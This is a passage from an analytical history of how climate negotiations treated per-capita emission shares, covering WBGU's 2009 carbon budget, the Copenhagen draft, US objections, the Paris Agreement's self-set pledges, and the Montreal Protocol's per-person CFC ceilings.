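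The scheme also could not make a government collect the money from its rich citizens. In their 2009 journal article *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, Baer, Kartha and colleagues noted that the scheme did not directly challenge the sovereignty of states. India could have met its obligation with a kerosene tax that fell mainly on the poor. CSE's scheme had the same weakness.

### From a treaty proposal to a yardstick

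In *The greenhouse development rights framework for global burden sharing*, Baer (2012) continued to present the scheme as a design for a global agreement. He considered its prospects in the next phase of the talks and described it as one of the best known of many proposals for sharing the burden. He still held that every country should owe something, because every country has some wealthy people. No climate treaty had adopted the index.

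The Greenhouse Development Rights index has been used outside the negotiations. On the project's website, EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute describe it as the basis of an online calculator and of a scorecard that compares national pledges with each country's fair share. Civil-society groups have used such comparisons to review the fairness of pledges. Users of the calculator can choose their own start year, threshold and weights, and see what any country would owe. These adjustable settings would have made a treaty hard to negotiate, but they help campaigners, who can judge a pledge by several standards without persuading any government to accept one of them.

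## National carbon budgets per person and the Copenhagen conference

EcoEquity replaced equal shares with an index based on income. Other researchers kept equal shares, and by 2009 several groups wanted to divide a single carbon budget covering many decades. Earlier, CSE had divided the amount the sinks absorb in a year, and Meyer's scheme had divided a world total that governments would set for each year.

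Because warming depends on total emissions, a country's emissions on the way to an equal yearly level matter too. In the earlier example with convergence in 2050, Corran ends at the same 1.5 tonnes a person as Maravel, but by then it has received more than two and a half times its equal share of the total. Under a budget divided equally per person at the start, Corran would get 11.25 billion tonnes to use whenever it liked. That would last a little over nine years at its starting rate of 1.2 billion tonnes a year, while Maravel's 101.25 billion tonnes would last 56 years at Maravel's own starting rate.

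### The German scheme of 2009

In 2003, WBGU recommended convergence by 2050. In 2009 it advised governments to divide a carbon budget instead, and it wanted them to adopt the idea at the climate conference in Copenhagen that December. WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma* starts from a study that estimated a two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C if people emitted no more than 1,160 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050. People had emitted about 350 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2009, and WBGU set aside 60 billion for deforestation and other changes in land use. That left 750 billion tonnes from fossil sources for 2010 to 2050, which governments would divide among countries in proportion to population.

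Governments would have to agree on only four things: the first and last years of the period, the acceptable risk of passing 2 °C, and the year of the population count. With WBGU's choices, each person alive in 2010 gets about 110 tonnes, or 2.7 tonnes a year. The table also includes an alternative that starts the count in 1990 and accepts less risk, which WBGU calculated but did not recommend. Amounts in the table are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the years assume that emissions stay at their 2008 level.

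| | Emissions, 2008 | Budget from 2010 | Years it lasts | Left after 2009 if the count starts in 1990 | Years it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 | 9 | 10 | −0.9 | none |
| United States | 6.1 | 35 | 6 | −56 | none |
| China | 6.2 | 148 | 24 | 164 | 26 |
| India | 1.5 | 133 | 88 | 156 | 103 |
| World | 30 | 750 | 25 | 600 | 20 |

If American emissions fell in a straight line from 2010, they would have to reach zero within eleven years. WBGU did not expect that to happen, so it relied on trade. In its example, the highest emitters buy 122 billion tonnes of allowances over the forty years, a middle group of countries buys 41 billion, and low emitters sell all 163 billion. At the $50 a tonne used earlier, the sellers would receive about $200 billion a year. China accounted for three-quarters of the middle group's emissions, so it would probably have been a buyer, while India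 would have been a seller.

WBGU had rejected a cut-off date for population counts in 2003, but now it fixed the count at its 2010 level and suggested that this might even encourage slower population growth. Stefan Rahmstorf, one of its members, told Inside Climate News that growing countries would have less carbon dioxide per person "just as they have to make do with less land per capita". The land comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no treaty assigns land by headcount.

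WBGU wanted governments to make the national budgets legally binding, so its scheme would have put a per-capita entitlement into a treaty. It also thought a formula would spare governments from haggling over separate targets for about a hundred countries. Negotiators never took up the formula, though litigants later used national budgets in court, and economists still calculate them. Paulus, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out equal cumulative shares of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C and tested whether poorer countries could keep growing within them.

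### What an earlier start year does for China

WBGU thought 1990 was a defensible starting year because governments had been fully informed about the climate problem by then. It rejected 1990 as politically difficult, since that start would leave industrialised countries too little room, and proposed a separate payment for their emissions since 1990. EcoEquity's *Solving the climate dilemma* (2009), a review of the scheme, called this "an odd model of historical responsibility". The objection is fair, because a payment of unspecified size is worth less than a budget with the debt stated in tonnes.

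Chinese and Indian versions counted emissions from further back. In 2009 researchers at China's two main state academies published budgets that ran from 1900 to 2050. Indian officials counted from 1850, and Down To Earth's *What equals effective* (2007) divided each country's emissions since the early 1900s by its living population. That gave a "natural debt" of 1,050 tonnes per American, 68 per Chinese person and 25 per Indian.

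The table's two columns divide different world totals, so the difference of 16 billion tonnes between China's figures understates what it gains from a 1990 start. If both columns left 600 billion tonnes for the future, China would get about 118 billion with a 2010 start. Starting in 1990 with the same population shares raises that to 142 billion, because China produced only 15 per cent of world emissions in those twenty years with about a fifth of the people. Counting people in 1990, when China's share of world population was larger, adds another 22 billion. India also gains from the earlier start, going from 106 billion to 176 billion, but it loses 20 billion if the population count moves back to 1990. The two countries would therefore have agreed on the start year but disagreed about which year's population to use.

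India also stood to gain more than China from counting past emissions. By India's figures, China caused 7.3 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1850 and 2000, and India 2 per cent. For every 100 billion tonnes of those emissions that governments count, China's remaining budget grows by about 12 billion tonnes, or two years of its emissions at the 2008 rate. India's grows by nearly 16 billion, or more than ten years. China's advantage was also shrinking. In 2008 its fossil fuel emissions were 4.6 tonnes per person, already above the world average of 4.4, so counting more recent years would reduce its remaining share.

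### Singh's promise and Merkel's support

Heads of government also briefly seemed to be moving towards equal shares. On 8 June 2007 Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, spoke to the leaders of the G8 group of rich countries and four other large developing countries at Heiligendamm in Germany. In the text printed in *Memorandum by the High Commission of India* (2008), he said India was determined that its emissions per person "are not going to exceed those of developed countries". Angela Merkel, the host, welcomed the approach. Later that year, according to WBGU, she and Singh jointly proposed long-term convergence of emissions per person as a basis for climate agreements. Neither gave a convergence year or a final level.

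Pasricha, reporting for Voice of America when Singh repeated the promise in New Delhi, concluded that it essentially meant India would not commit to reducing emissions. That was close to true at the time. India's ceiling under the promise is its population multiplied by average emissions per person in rich countries. Even at the European average of 9 tonnes, 1.2 billion Indians could have emitted about 11 billion tonnes a year, seven times their actual emissions. But the ceiling falls as rich countries cut their emissions. If Europeans had cut theirs by 80 per cent, to 1.8 tonnes each, India's limit would have been about 2.2 billion tonnes, less than 50 per cent above what it emitted in 2008.

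In April 2008, Shyam Saran, Singh's climate envoy, told business leaders in Mumbai that the promise meant India had accepted a limit, and that the more ambitious the rich countries were, the lower the limit India would accept. In the same talk he insisted that India had no legal obligation to take on binding reductions, either then or after 2012. Singh had also said at Heiligendamm that the time was "not ripe" for developing countries to accept quantitative targets. So writing the promise into a treaty would have set a population-based ceiling, but India did not want that.

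Saran also compared American climate policy with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and which India has never signed. He summed up the principle as "I get to keep what I have because I got here first". He was criticizing the American demand that India and China accept obligations alongside the United States, but the phrase also describes grandfathering well.

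According to The Hindu, Singh later said he had made the Heiligendamm promise in keeping with the principle that every citizen of the globe has "equal entitlement of the global atmospheric space". That principle is stronger than the promise, which would have let Americans emit twice as much as Indians forever, provided Indians never emitted more than the average person in the rich countries. Equal entitlement would have required Americans to cut their emissions or pay for the excess.

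In July 2009 Singh joined sixteen other leaders in a declaration that warming ought not to exceed 2 °C. Critics at home said this could oblige India to limit its emissions. Singh told parliament that this was "a one-sided and misleading interpretation", according to Deccan Herald, and legally he was right. But a temperature limit implies a global carbon budget, and India could not get the fair share it had been asking for since 1991 without a global total that would limit its own emissions too.

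### The Danish draft

The Copenhagen conference opened on 7 December 2009. On the second day the *Guardian* published a draft agreement that the Danish government, as host, had been showing to selected countries. The leaked version dated from 27 November, according to Dialogue Earth, and the Danes had probably revised it since. SourceWatch's *Copenhagen Agreement* reproduces the main clauses. Under the draft, world emissions would fall by at least 50 per cent between 1990 and 2050, and developed countries would support a goal of cutting theirs by 80 per cent or more.

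The controversy was about two per-person limits that do not appear in these clauses. By subtraction, the clauses' two percentages determine how much developing countries can emit, and some of those countries had calculated this in a confidential analysis. According to the *Guardian* report, reprinted in The Ecologist as *Copenhagen climate summit in disarray after 'Danish text' leak*, they found that in 2050 people in poor countries could emit no more than 1.44 tonnes each, while people in rich countries could emit 2.67 tonnes. The newspaper called these tonnes of carbon, but they must be tonnes of carbon dioxide. As carbon, 2.67 tonnes would equal 9.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is more than the average European emitted in 2008 and so could not be the result of an 80 per cent cut.

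The next day an article on the climate blog of the oil company Shell (2009) checked the calculation using its own assumptions about forests, ships and aircraft. It also found that people in developed countries would each emit nearly twice as much energy-related carbon dioxide as people in developing countries. It calculated that, for emissions per person to be equal in 2050, developed countries would have to cut their total emissions by 88 per cent instead of 80. Developing countries would still have to cut their energy emissions by about 30 per cent from the level of the time, compared with about 45 per cent under the draft.

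Equal limits would have eased the restrictions on poor countries but not removed them. Most people live in developing countries, so an equal limit would have been much closer to the draft's 1.44 tonnes for those countries than to its 2.67 for rich ones. China emitted an average of 4.6 tonnes per person and would have had to cut that by more than half under either version. India emitted about 1.1 tonnes per person and could have emitted slightly more. Although Chinese delegates had good reason to denounce the draft as unequal, they had less reason to ask for equal limits.

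In public, the developing countries complained mostly about procedure and the Kyoto Protocol. Lumumba Di-Aping of Sudan, who spoke for the G-77 and China, said the draft would destroy both the protocol and the convention and rob developing countries of a "just, equitable and fair share of the atmospheric space" (Raman, 2009, *Leaked Danish text dominates corridor talk at Copenhagen*). He did not say how large a fair share would be. Yvo de Boer, the UN's climate chief, told reporters that the draft was only an informal basis for discussion, while the Danish government issued a press release denying that the draft existed. The Daily Beast (2009) repeated a single unnamed insider's claim that China, India and Brazil had helped write the draft, but Raman heard from a delegate who had seen the text and could not get a copy. Both accounts could be true, since the Danes had invited some developing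 countries to their meetings and left out others.

Campaigners who wanted equal shares disagreed about what the draft was. An analysis in Down To Earth criticised it as contraction and convergence "rather than equal entitlements". Afterwards, in *Copenhagen blame game sparked by failure to properly explain Danish Text*, Meyer and O'Connell argued that the conference had come close to agreeing on an equitable solution, and that politicians had failed to spell out their support for Meyer's model, contraction and convergence. The figures give this only weak support. The draft included contraction and would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor, but it set no date for closing the gap and left it at nearly two to one at mid-century.

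### Brazil, South Africa, India and China

Brazil, South Africa, India and China negotiated together at Copenhagen. In *Brokenhagen*, a Danish analysis of the conference, Andersen writes that China allied itself with the other three against Denmark and the rich countries when the organisers gave up on a legal treaty and aimed for a political deal, a change China was unhappy with. Like the wider G-77, the four wanted rich countries to take new binding targets under Kyoto, and they opposed binding limits or a fixed peak year for themselves.

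On the last day, 18 December, heads of government bargained over a short text. According to Scientific American (2009), the United States, China, India and South Africa were among the countries that put it forward. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) is the version that the conference president submitted. In it, the leaders recognised the 2 °C limit and agreed that rich countries would list emission targets for 2020 and developing countries would list actions, with each government filling in its own entry. The accord omits the 50 per cent goal for the world and the 80 per cent goal for rich countries, so nobody could calculate the emissions left for developing countries or compare them per person.

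The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, presented the accord to the full conference at about three in the morning and proposed an hour's pause to read it. Harvard Kennedy School's case study describes how Claudia Salerno of Venezuela banged her country's name plate on the table until her hand bled. Because several countries objected, the conference only "took note" of the accord, which would have had no legal force even if adopted.

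The pledges that followed from the four countries were measured against economic output or expected emissions, and none took account of population. China promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, and India by 20 to 25 per cent. Brazil and South Africa promised cuts relative to the emissions they would otherwise have expected. A country that promises a 40 per cent cut per unit of output can keep its promise and still emit 20 per cent more than before if its output doubles.

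### From carbon space to sustainable development

Jairam Ramesh became India's environment minister in May 2009. Shortly before the Copenhagen conference, he announced in parliament the pledge on emissions per unit of output. He wanted India to be seen as offering solutions, and he was less attached than his predecessors to the demand for equal shares.

The old demand had been for something measurable. In July 2008 Singh had called for "an equitable burden and carbon space sharing paradigm", and carbon space is measured in tonnes. A statement published by the Embassy of India in Washington was already vaguer. It called "an equal per-capita entitlement to equal sustainable development" unassailable, so the entitlement was now to development, which can't be measured in tonnes. In 2010 Ramesh promoted the phrase "equitable access to sustainable development", which dropped both "per capita" and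 "entitlement". That December the phrase entered the decisions of the Cancún conference, where governments agreed to work towards a global goal for 2050 on that basis.

Critics in India saw this as giving away the country's strongest argument, but WBGU's figures suggest that it was worth less to India than they thought. India's 133 billion tonnes would last 88 years only if emissions stayed at the 2008 level, and Saran had told his audience in Mumbai that energy use was growing by about 4 per cent a year. If emissions grew at that rate, the budget would run out after about 39 years, almost exactly as the period ended. India would then have had little or nothing to sell, and would have faced a binding limit just as its emissions reached their highest level. Revenue from selling allowances was supposed to slow that growth, and had that worked, India would have come out ahead. But India would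 have had to trust rich countries to keep paying for decades, and the United States had not ratified Kyoto.

Even CSE's side had begun to treat equal shares as a temporary measure. Down To Earth wrote in December 2007 that the shares' most important purpose was to bring developing countries into a shift away from fossil fuels, and that they would become "increasingly redundant" once the shift was under way.

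For the other three the effects varied a good deal:

- China would have had to buy allowances or halt its growth in emissions almost at once. If its emissions kept rising until about 2020, WBGU calculated, it would have to cut them to virtually zero by 2050.
- South Africa burned so much coal that WBGU put it in the same group as the United States and Germany. Its share would have lasted less than twenty years.
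- Brazil had enough for 46 years, but only because WBGU left deforestation to a separate agreement.

China's position had changed most since 1991, when CSE's scheme would have paid it for unused allowances. Business Standard's *Justice in climate cooperation* reports that China's emissions rose from 2.9 tonnes a person in 1995 to 8.4 later, and treats this rise as the main argument against exempting developing countries. At Kyoto, India and China had backed the same amendment on equitable entitlements, but by 2009 a per-capita formula would have made India a seller of allowances and China a buyer.

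India could have pressed for the formula anyway, with support from African countries that emitted very little. But it would have had to oppose China, whose support it needed to resist binding limits, and rich countries that had refused the same idea for eighteen years. A phrase about access to sustainable development required no concession from any of the four. South Africa could accept it as readily as India because it set no figure for either country.

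## The Paris Agreement and the choice of self-set national pledges

A year after Cancún, governments met in Durban, South Africa, to decide what should follow Kyoto. In the final hours, negotiators from rich and developing countries settled the last disputes in a huddle. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, reportedly told the others, "If equity's in, we're out." The journal article *If Equity's In, We're Out* (2012) interprets this as a threat to refuse any decision that contained the word. The quotation is second-hand, but an Indian account is consistent with it. R. R. Rashmi, India's lead negotiator, told a CSE meeting a year later that the drafters had written "under the convention" because one country disliked the word "equity". Narain writes in *US, equity and the elephants in the room* that it was common knowledge that the country was the United States.

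The Durban conference launched talks on a new agreement with legal force, "applicable to all Parties", to be finished by 2015. Equal per-capita shares need a limit for every country, and the 1995 Berlin Mandate had ruled out new limits for developing countries. Durban removed that obstacle, but by then the United States did not want any formula.

### The American case against a formula

At a workshop in Bonn in May 2012, many participants from developing countries wanted to put equity into practice, including through a carbon budget, according to Chiew's *Workshop examines Equity as Enabler not Impediment to Ambition*. Others replied that no single approach would work, because countries understood equity differently.

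In a speech at Dartmouth College that August, excerpted on the climate blog Hill Heat, Stern described the usual assumption that governments agree on a global climate goal and negotiate targets strict enough to meet it, and the treaty then drives action at home. He said this made "perfect sense on paper", but he thought the countries that mattered were unlikely to agree to anything so prescriptive. Insisting on a structure that would guarantee the 2 °C goal, he said, would "only lead to deadlock".

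Some news outlets ran headlines saying the United States had abandoned the temperature goal. Shell (2012) noted on its climate blog that two days later Stern said the policy had not changed. His statements were consistent, because a government can support a temperature goal while refusing to turn it into an emissions total for countries to divide. But a per-capita share requires a total, so his position ruled one out whatever Americans thought about population.

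Jonathan Pershing, Stern's deputy by the end of 2012, was blunter. At Kyoto he had told India that per-capita entitlements were "elements for the future", perhaps for the next agreement. In Doha at the end of 2012, with the next agreement under negotiation, he told a private briefing for campaigners that nobody could divide up the atmosphere. Down To Earth published his remarks in *'We cannot sell the idea of equity back home,' says US negotiator*. Under one formula, he said, the United States would have to go "down to negative 37 per cent" while India could still grow a good deal. He added, "I can't really sell that to the Congress back home."

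Pershing may have meant a 37 per cent cut, or a limit below zero like those in Greenhouse Development Rights. An equal yearly share would instead have been 4.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a person at 2008 levels. Americans emitted about 20 tonnes each, so they would have had to cut by nearly four-fifths. The American pledge was a 17 per cent cut by 2020, which Pershing said was unlikely to change. That left each American roughly 15 tonnes a year, more than five times the 2.7 tonnes in WBGU's budget. Pershing was probably right about Congress under any of these formulas.

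After the remarks appeared, the American tone softened. Stern told the full conference that the United States would welcome a discussion of equity, because the talks would fail without common ground on it. Narain wondered whether the publicity had helped. She urged Rashmi to walk out if the new text weakened equity further. Rashmi answered, "Negotiations are about what is possible", according to the Brookings Institution.

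Stern (2013) set out the American case most fully in *The New Climate Negotiations*, a speech he gave in Abu Dhabi. He argued that strict targets with penalties were "ambition on paper", because governments would reject obligations that threatened their growth. He found it "hard to imagine" how more than 190 parties could successfully negotiate targets. He thought governments were more likely to carry out plans based on their own policies, and that each should be free to choose its measure, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of output or the share of clean energy. He also warned that under a strict regime countries might "lowball their commitments for fear of not meeting them".

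The number of parties is a good argument against bargaining over targets one by one, as governments did at Kyoto, but a weaker one against a formula, which would produce all the targets from one negotiation. WBGU had recommended a formula partly for that reason. However, governments would have fought over the formula's start year and population date, because each choice was worth billions of dollars. The evidence on lowballing is mixed. At Kyoto the American offer rose from zero to 7 per cent during the bargaining, but the United States never ratified the result. Stern also did not mention that when countries choose their own measures, nobody can compare the pledges per person, or add them up, without first forecasting economic growth.

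Stern also pointed out that developing countries produced about 55 per cent of the world's emissions and would produce some 65 per cent by 2030. He wanted to replace the convention's two lists of rich and poor countries with a spectrum, on which China or Brazil would do more than a poor country. This is an argument against the lists but not against equal per-capita shares, which would also have ignored the lists and required more of China than of Ethiopia.

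In October 2013 Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, spoke at Chatham House, a London research institute, and called rigidity "a potential roadblock" (Yeo, *USA reveals red lines for 2015 climate change deal*). He called developing countries' wish to keep room for development "entirely legitimate" and said self-set commitments should satisfy it (quoted in Evans 2013, *US sets out big statement of global climate policy*). This was probably the most attractive part of the offer for India and China. A share of the carbon budget would have given them room to grow up to a set limit, whereas self-set pledges let them choose the limit themselves.

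### The Africa Group's equity framework

African governments looked for a compromise between a fixed formula and letting each country choose its own pledge. In Bonn in June 2013, Gambia, speaking for the least developed countries, called for an "equity reference framework", a shared set of indicators for judging what was fair. South Africa and Kenya supported it, according to Third World Network, a campaigning organisation that reports on the talks. At the same meeting, Ethiopia proposed allocating atmospheric space to every country, taking account of historical emissions per person. Ethiopia's proposal would have created a per-capita entitlement if written into a treaty, but the weaker framework attracted more support.

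The Africa Group (2013) took up the framework that October, in a submission that Swaziland filed on its behalf. Xolisa Ngwadla, a South African researcher, had worked out the idea the year before. Ngwadla and Rajamani (2014), in *Operationalising an equity reference framework in the climate change regime*, explained how it would run:

1. Each government proposes its own contribution.
2. Experts calculate the total effort that the temperature goal requires.
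3. They work out each country's fair part of that effort from indicators of historical responsibility, current capability and development needs.
4. They compare the proposals with the fair parts.
5. Governments meet, defend their proposals and, it is hoped, raise them.

Ngwadla wanted the assessment to be non-binding but the commitments to be binding, in a passage that Baer and colleagues reprinted on their project's website. The framework would therefore not have assigned any country a quantity. Population would have mattered only if governments chose per-person indicators. Climate Action Network (2013), a coalition of environmental groups, argued that a short list of well-designed indicators would be enough to expose free riders in both rich and poor countries.

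Governments on both sides would not accept even this. When they discussed the framework in Warsaw in November 2013, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a coalition that included India, China and Saudi Arabia, resisted it. Ngwadla and Rajamani report that these countries thought it eroded the division between Annex I and the rest. The framework did not abolish that division, but it would have applied the same indicators to every country. China had reason to fear the result, because its share of the world's obligation nearly tripled between 2010 and 2030 on the index that Baer and colleagues had published.

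Among rich countries, the United States, Australia and their allies objected and favoured a looser system with no common standard of fairness. In Warsaw the United States and the European Union also rejected a Brazilian call for an equity metric, according to a Bloomberg headline listed by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013). Ngwadla and Rajamani had foreseen that the more binding the framework was, the more strongly governments would contest it. They offered four versions, from an article in the treaty to a process outside it, but the conference, which works by consensus, adopted none of them.

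The Warsaw conference instead invited every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution". Ngwadla and Rajamani thought the word "intended" left room for a government to revise its plan after an assessment. In Lima in December 2014, however, governments asked the UN secretariat to estimate only the combined effect of all the plans, so nobody would officially compare any one country's plan with its fair share. The four countries that had been partners in Copenhagen disagreed in Lima over the chairs' draft. According to Third World Network, India and China rejected it as a basis for talks, while South Africa and Brazil said they could work with it after minor changes.

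By October 2015 the Africa Group (2015) was itself proposing "nationally determined" targets for all countries. Under its draft, developed countries "shall" undertake them and developing countries "should". The group kept this difference in legal force but no longer sought a common measure for the size of targets.

### What the Paris Agreement binds states to do

The United States had meanwhile settled the main question with China, and in November 2014 the two presidents announced their national targets together. Stern (2015), in *Testimony of Special Envoy for Climate Change Todd D. Stern*, told a Senate subcommittee that more than 150 countries had since published their own. He said the United States strongly backed targets that were not legally binding and would not accept Kyoto's approach of binding only developed countries. Non-binding targets also allowed President Obama to join the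 agreement without a new Senate vote.

The firm duties in the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, are procedural. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive contributions. It must submit a new one every five years, with enough information for others to understand it, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. Experts then review the reports. A country could meet all these duties while pledging a cut of 1 per cent. Each country chooses the size of its pledge, although the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that this freedom has limits.

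The Paris Agreement includes the word "equity", which Stern had reportedly refused in Durban. Under Article 2.2, parties are to implement the agreement "to reflect equity" and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, "in the light of different national circumstances". Article 4.3 applies that principle to each country's contribution, which is also to reflect its "highest possible ambition". Both articles use the verb "will", which is weaker than "shall" but stronger than "should". The phrase about national circumstances, taken from the American and Chinese announcement of 2014, allows each government to argue from its own situation. The United States could accept "equity" in Paris because no article explains how to measure it.

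### How governments explain that their pledges are fair

In Lima, and again in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments invited each country to explain how its contribution was "fair and ambitious, in the light of its national circumstances". This explanation is the closest thing to a test of fairness. In 2018 governments made it compulsory from each country's second contribution onwards, but they did not say which arguments count, and no official body assesses the answers.

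With no agreed standard, governments pick the comparison that suits them. In its 2015 plan, the European Union pointed out that its yearly emissions per person had fallen from 12 tonnes in 1990 to 9 in 2012 and would reach about 6 in 2030. In its plan of the same year, the United States argued that it would roughly double the pace of its own cuts. The European figures are per person, but they compare Europeans with their own past rather than with an equal share of the world's remaining budget. About 5 of the 6 tonnes are carbon dioxide, and the carbon dioxide budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C came to about 50 tonnes per person from 2020. If Europeans had already been down to 5 tonnes a year in 2020, their share would have lasted about ten years, until the target date of 2030. Their share of the looser 2 °C budget, about 169 tonnes each, would have lasted about 34 years.

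Poorer countries often cite their low emissions per person. This is a good reason for them to cut later than others, but it doesn't determine how much later or how deeply they should cut. World emissions of all greenhouse gases were 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, or about 7 tonnes a person, so a country at 3 tonnes can fairly call its emissions low whether it plans to stay there or rise to 6.

Another common argument is that a country causes only a small share of world emissions, but the size of that share depends mostly on where its borders lie. Suppose Corran, the rich country in the earlier example, broke up into a hundred states of a million people. Each would emit 12 million tonnes, or 0.4 per cent of the 3,000 million tonnes that Corran and Maravel emit together, and could call its share tiny. Its residents would still emit six times as much per person as people in Maravel. An equal per-capita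 rule would give each new state a hundredth of Corran's allowance, so breaking up would not increase the total.

The 2035 contributions of the European Union, China and the United States follow the same pattern, measuring each party against its own emissions, as Kyoto's targets did. The European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from their 1990 level. China promised to bring its emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak without saying how high the peak would be, so nobody could convert the pledge into tonnes per person at the time. The Biden administration promised to cut American emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from their 2005 level, and the Trump administration then abandoned the pledge.

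### What self-set pledges gained and what they left open

The case for self-set pledges is that they bring in more countries. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force and limited the emissions of about forty countries, while the Paris Agreement took less than eleven months and covers nearly every country. The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* names Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only countries outside it apart from the United States. A formula that asked Americans to cut their emissions by four-fifths or pay other countries for the difference would have had little chance of ratification.

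But the United States, whose domestic politics shaped the agreement's design, has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. Developing countries gave up any agreed division of the total partly to bring the United States in, and each country could choose its own target, but President Trump still reversed both Obama's decision to join and Biden's decision to rejoin. The United States also missed the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). Its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). That exit may be harder to reverse, because lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

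Evans complained in 2013 that under such a system countries do "whatever they figure they can manage" and hope that the results add up. He cited an International Energy Agency estimate that the Copenhagen pledges would lead to 3.6 to 5.3 °C of warming in the long term. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.6 °C of warming this century if the remaining countries keep their pledges, according to Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026). Pledges deserve only some of the credit for the improvement, because the two estimates use different methods and solar and wind power became cheaper. The 2026 figure is 0.3 degrees higher than the previous year's according to Harlan, and 0.1 degrees higher according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026).

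Self-set pledges could be unfair even if governments raised them until the total fitted 2 °C, because each country's share of emissions would still depend on what it had offered. A rich country that offered small cuts could end up with a larger share than a poor country that offered deep ones.

### India and the carbon budget in 2025 and 2026

India still makes this complaint while defending the system that gives rise to it. At the leaders' summit before the Belém conference, its ambassador to Brazil said developed countries had "disproportionately appropriated the global carbon budget" and should move to net-negative emissions, removing more from the air than they emit. In the same speech, reported in Asianet Newsable's *India Urges Developed Nations to Lead on Climate Action at COP30 Summit*, he promised to safeguard "the architecture of the Paris Agreement".

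India went further at the next conference, in Antalya, Türkiye. On 18 November 2026 its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, called equitable access to the remaining carbon budget "non-negotiable". A senior Indian negotiator added that India has about 17 per cent of the world's people and only 4 to 5 per cent of its cumulative emissions, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). But Yadav did not ask for an allocation. He wanted the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress, to inform countries without imposing obligations on them. He also wanted the programme on cutting emissions to stay "facilitative and non-prescriptive", according to Hindustan Times' *Global South cannot bear burden of historical emissions*.

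He also called for cooperation that would "account for climatic and demographic changes". This is the closest any recent Indian statement comes to bringing population back into the talks, but it is very vague. It could refer to India's growing population or to ageing in rich countries, and it sets no number for any country.

India has reasons to be vague about how many tonnes it should be allowed to emit. If the world has emitted about 40 billion tonnes a year since 2020, roughly 155 billion remain of the budget for 1.5 °C. A 17 per cent share would be about 26 billion tonnes, which would last India about eight years at its current rate of a little over 3 billion a year. India also added more to world emissions between 2023 and 2024 than any other large emitter, according to The New Indian Express' *India calls for equity, finance, and faster emission cuts by developed nations* (2025). Counting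 past emissions would still help India much more, but rich countries would then owe a debt too large to repay in allowances and would have to pay most of it in money.

Negotiators in Antalya did argue over exact sums of money. In Belém, governments had called for rich countries to provide at least $120 billion a year by 2035 to help poor countries adapt to climate change. Ngwadla, by now an adviser to the chair of the African negotiators, complained that rich countries were talking about doubling their 2019 payments, whereas he read the text as a promise to triple an earlier pledge.

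## Binding rules in which population did count

Outside the climate treaties, governments have sometimes used population to set how much a country may consume or emit. In 1987 they wrote a limit per person into the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2008 the British Parliament adopted a climate target that its advisers had based on an equal share of emissions for everyone on Earth, and since 2021 judges in Germany and Strasbourg have considered national carbon budgets calculated from population. The earlier test of whether a larger population alone would allow a country to consume or emit more can be applied to each rule.

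### 0.3 kilograms of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs that CSE included in its 1991 ranking. Industrialised countries had to cut their use by set percentages from 1986 levels, which is grandfathering. A separate article covered developing countries, and *Article 5*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives its original wording.

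A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year when the protocol took effect for it, or at any time in the next ten years. It could then make every required cut ten years later than the industrialised countries, "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, it could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. When its cuts began, it had to measure them from its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

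Maravel, the poor country in the earlier example, has 900 million people, so its ceiling would have been 270,000 tonnes a year. Suppose it consumed an average of 180,000 tonnes in 1995 to 1997. Under the timetable governments later agreed for the main CFCs, it would have had to hold consumption at or below 180,000 tonnes from July 1999, cut it to 90,000 in 2005 and 27,000 in 2007, and end it in 2010. Industrialised countries had to end theirs in 1996. If Maravel had broken its ceiling and consumed 360,000 tonnes, its cuts would still have started from 270,000.

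With twice as many people, Maravel would have had a ceiling of 540,000 tonnes, so Article 5 passes the test. A binding treaty set countries' ceilings according to their population, and it did so for CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases. But the ceiling applied only to developing countries, so it was not an equal share of a world total. It was closer to CSE's argument about survival emissions, since it left poor countries enough for basic needs without equalising the rest.

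Most developing countries were well under the limit. According to figures CSE used in 1991, CFCs from the average American caused about 1,700 times as much warming as those from the average Indian, so India could multiply its use many times before reaching the limit. A developing country above 0.3 kilograms had to follow the industrialised countries' timetable, though it could still qualify by cutting its consumption within the ten years.

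Industrialised countries also accepted a few per-person figures. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a government with new plants due to open by the end of 1990 could add their output to its 1986 baseline if its consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person. A later clause lets an industrialised country transfer part of its limit on HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, only if it used no more than 0.25 kilograms of the main CFCs per person in 1989. In both cases population helped decide who could use an exception, but the basic limit still came from past use.

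### What the fund added in 1990

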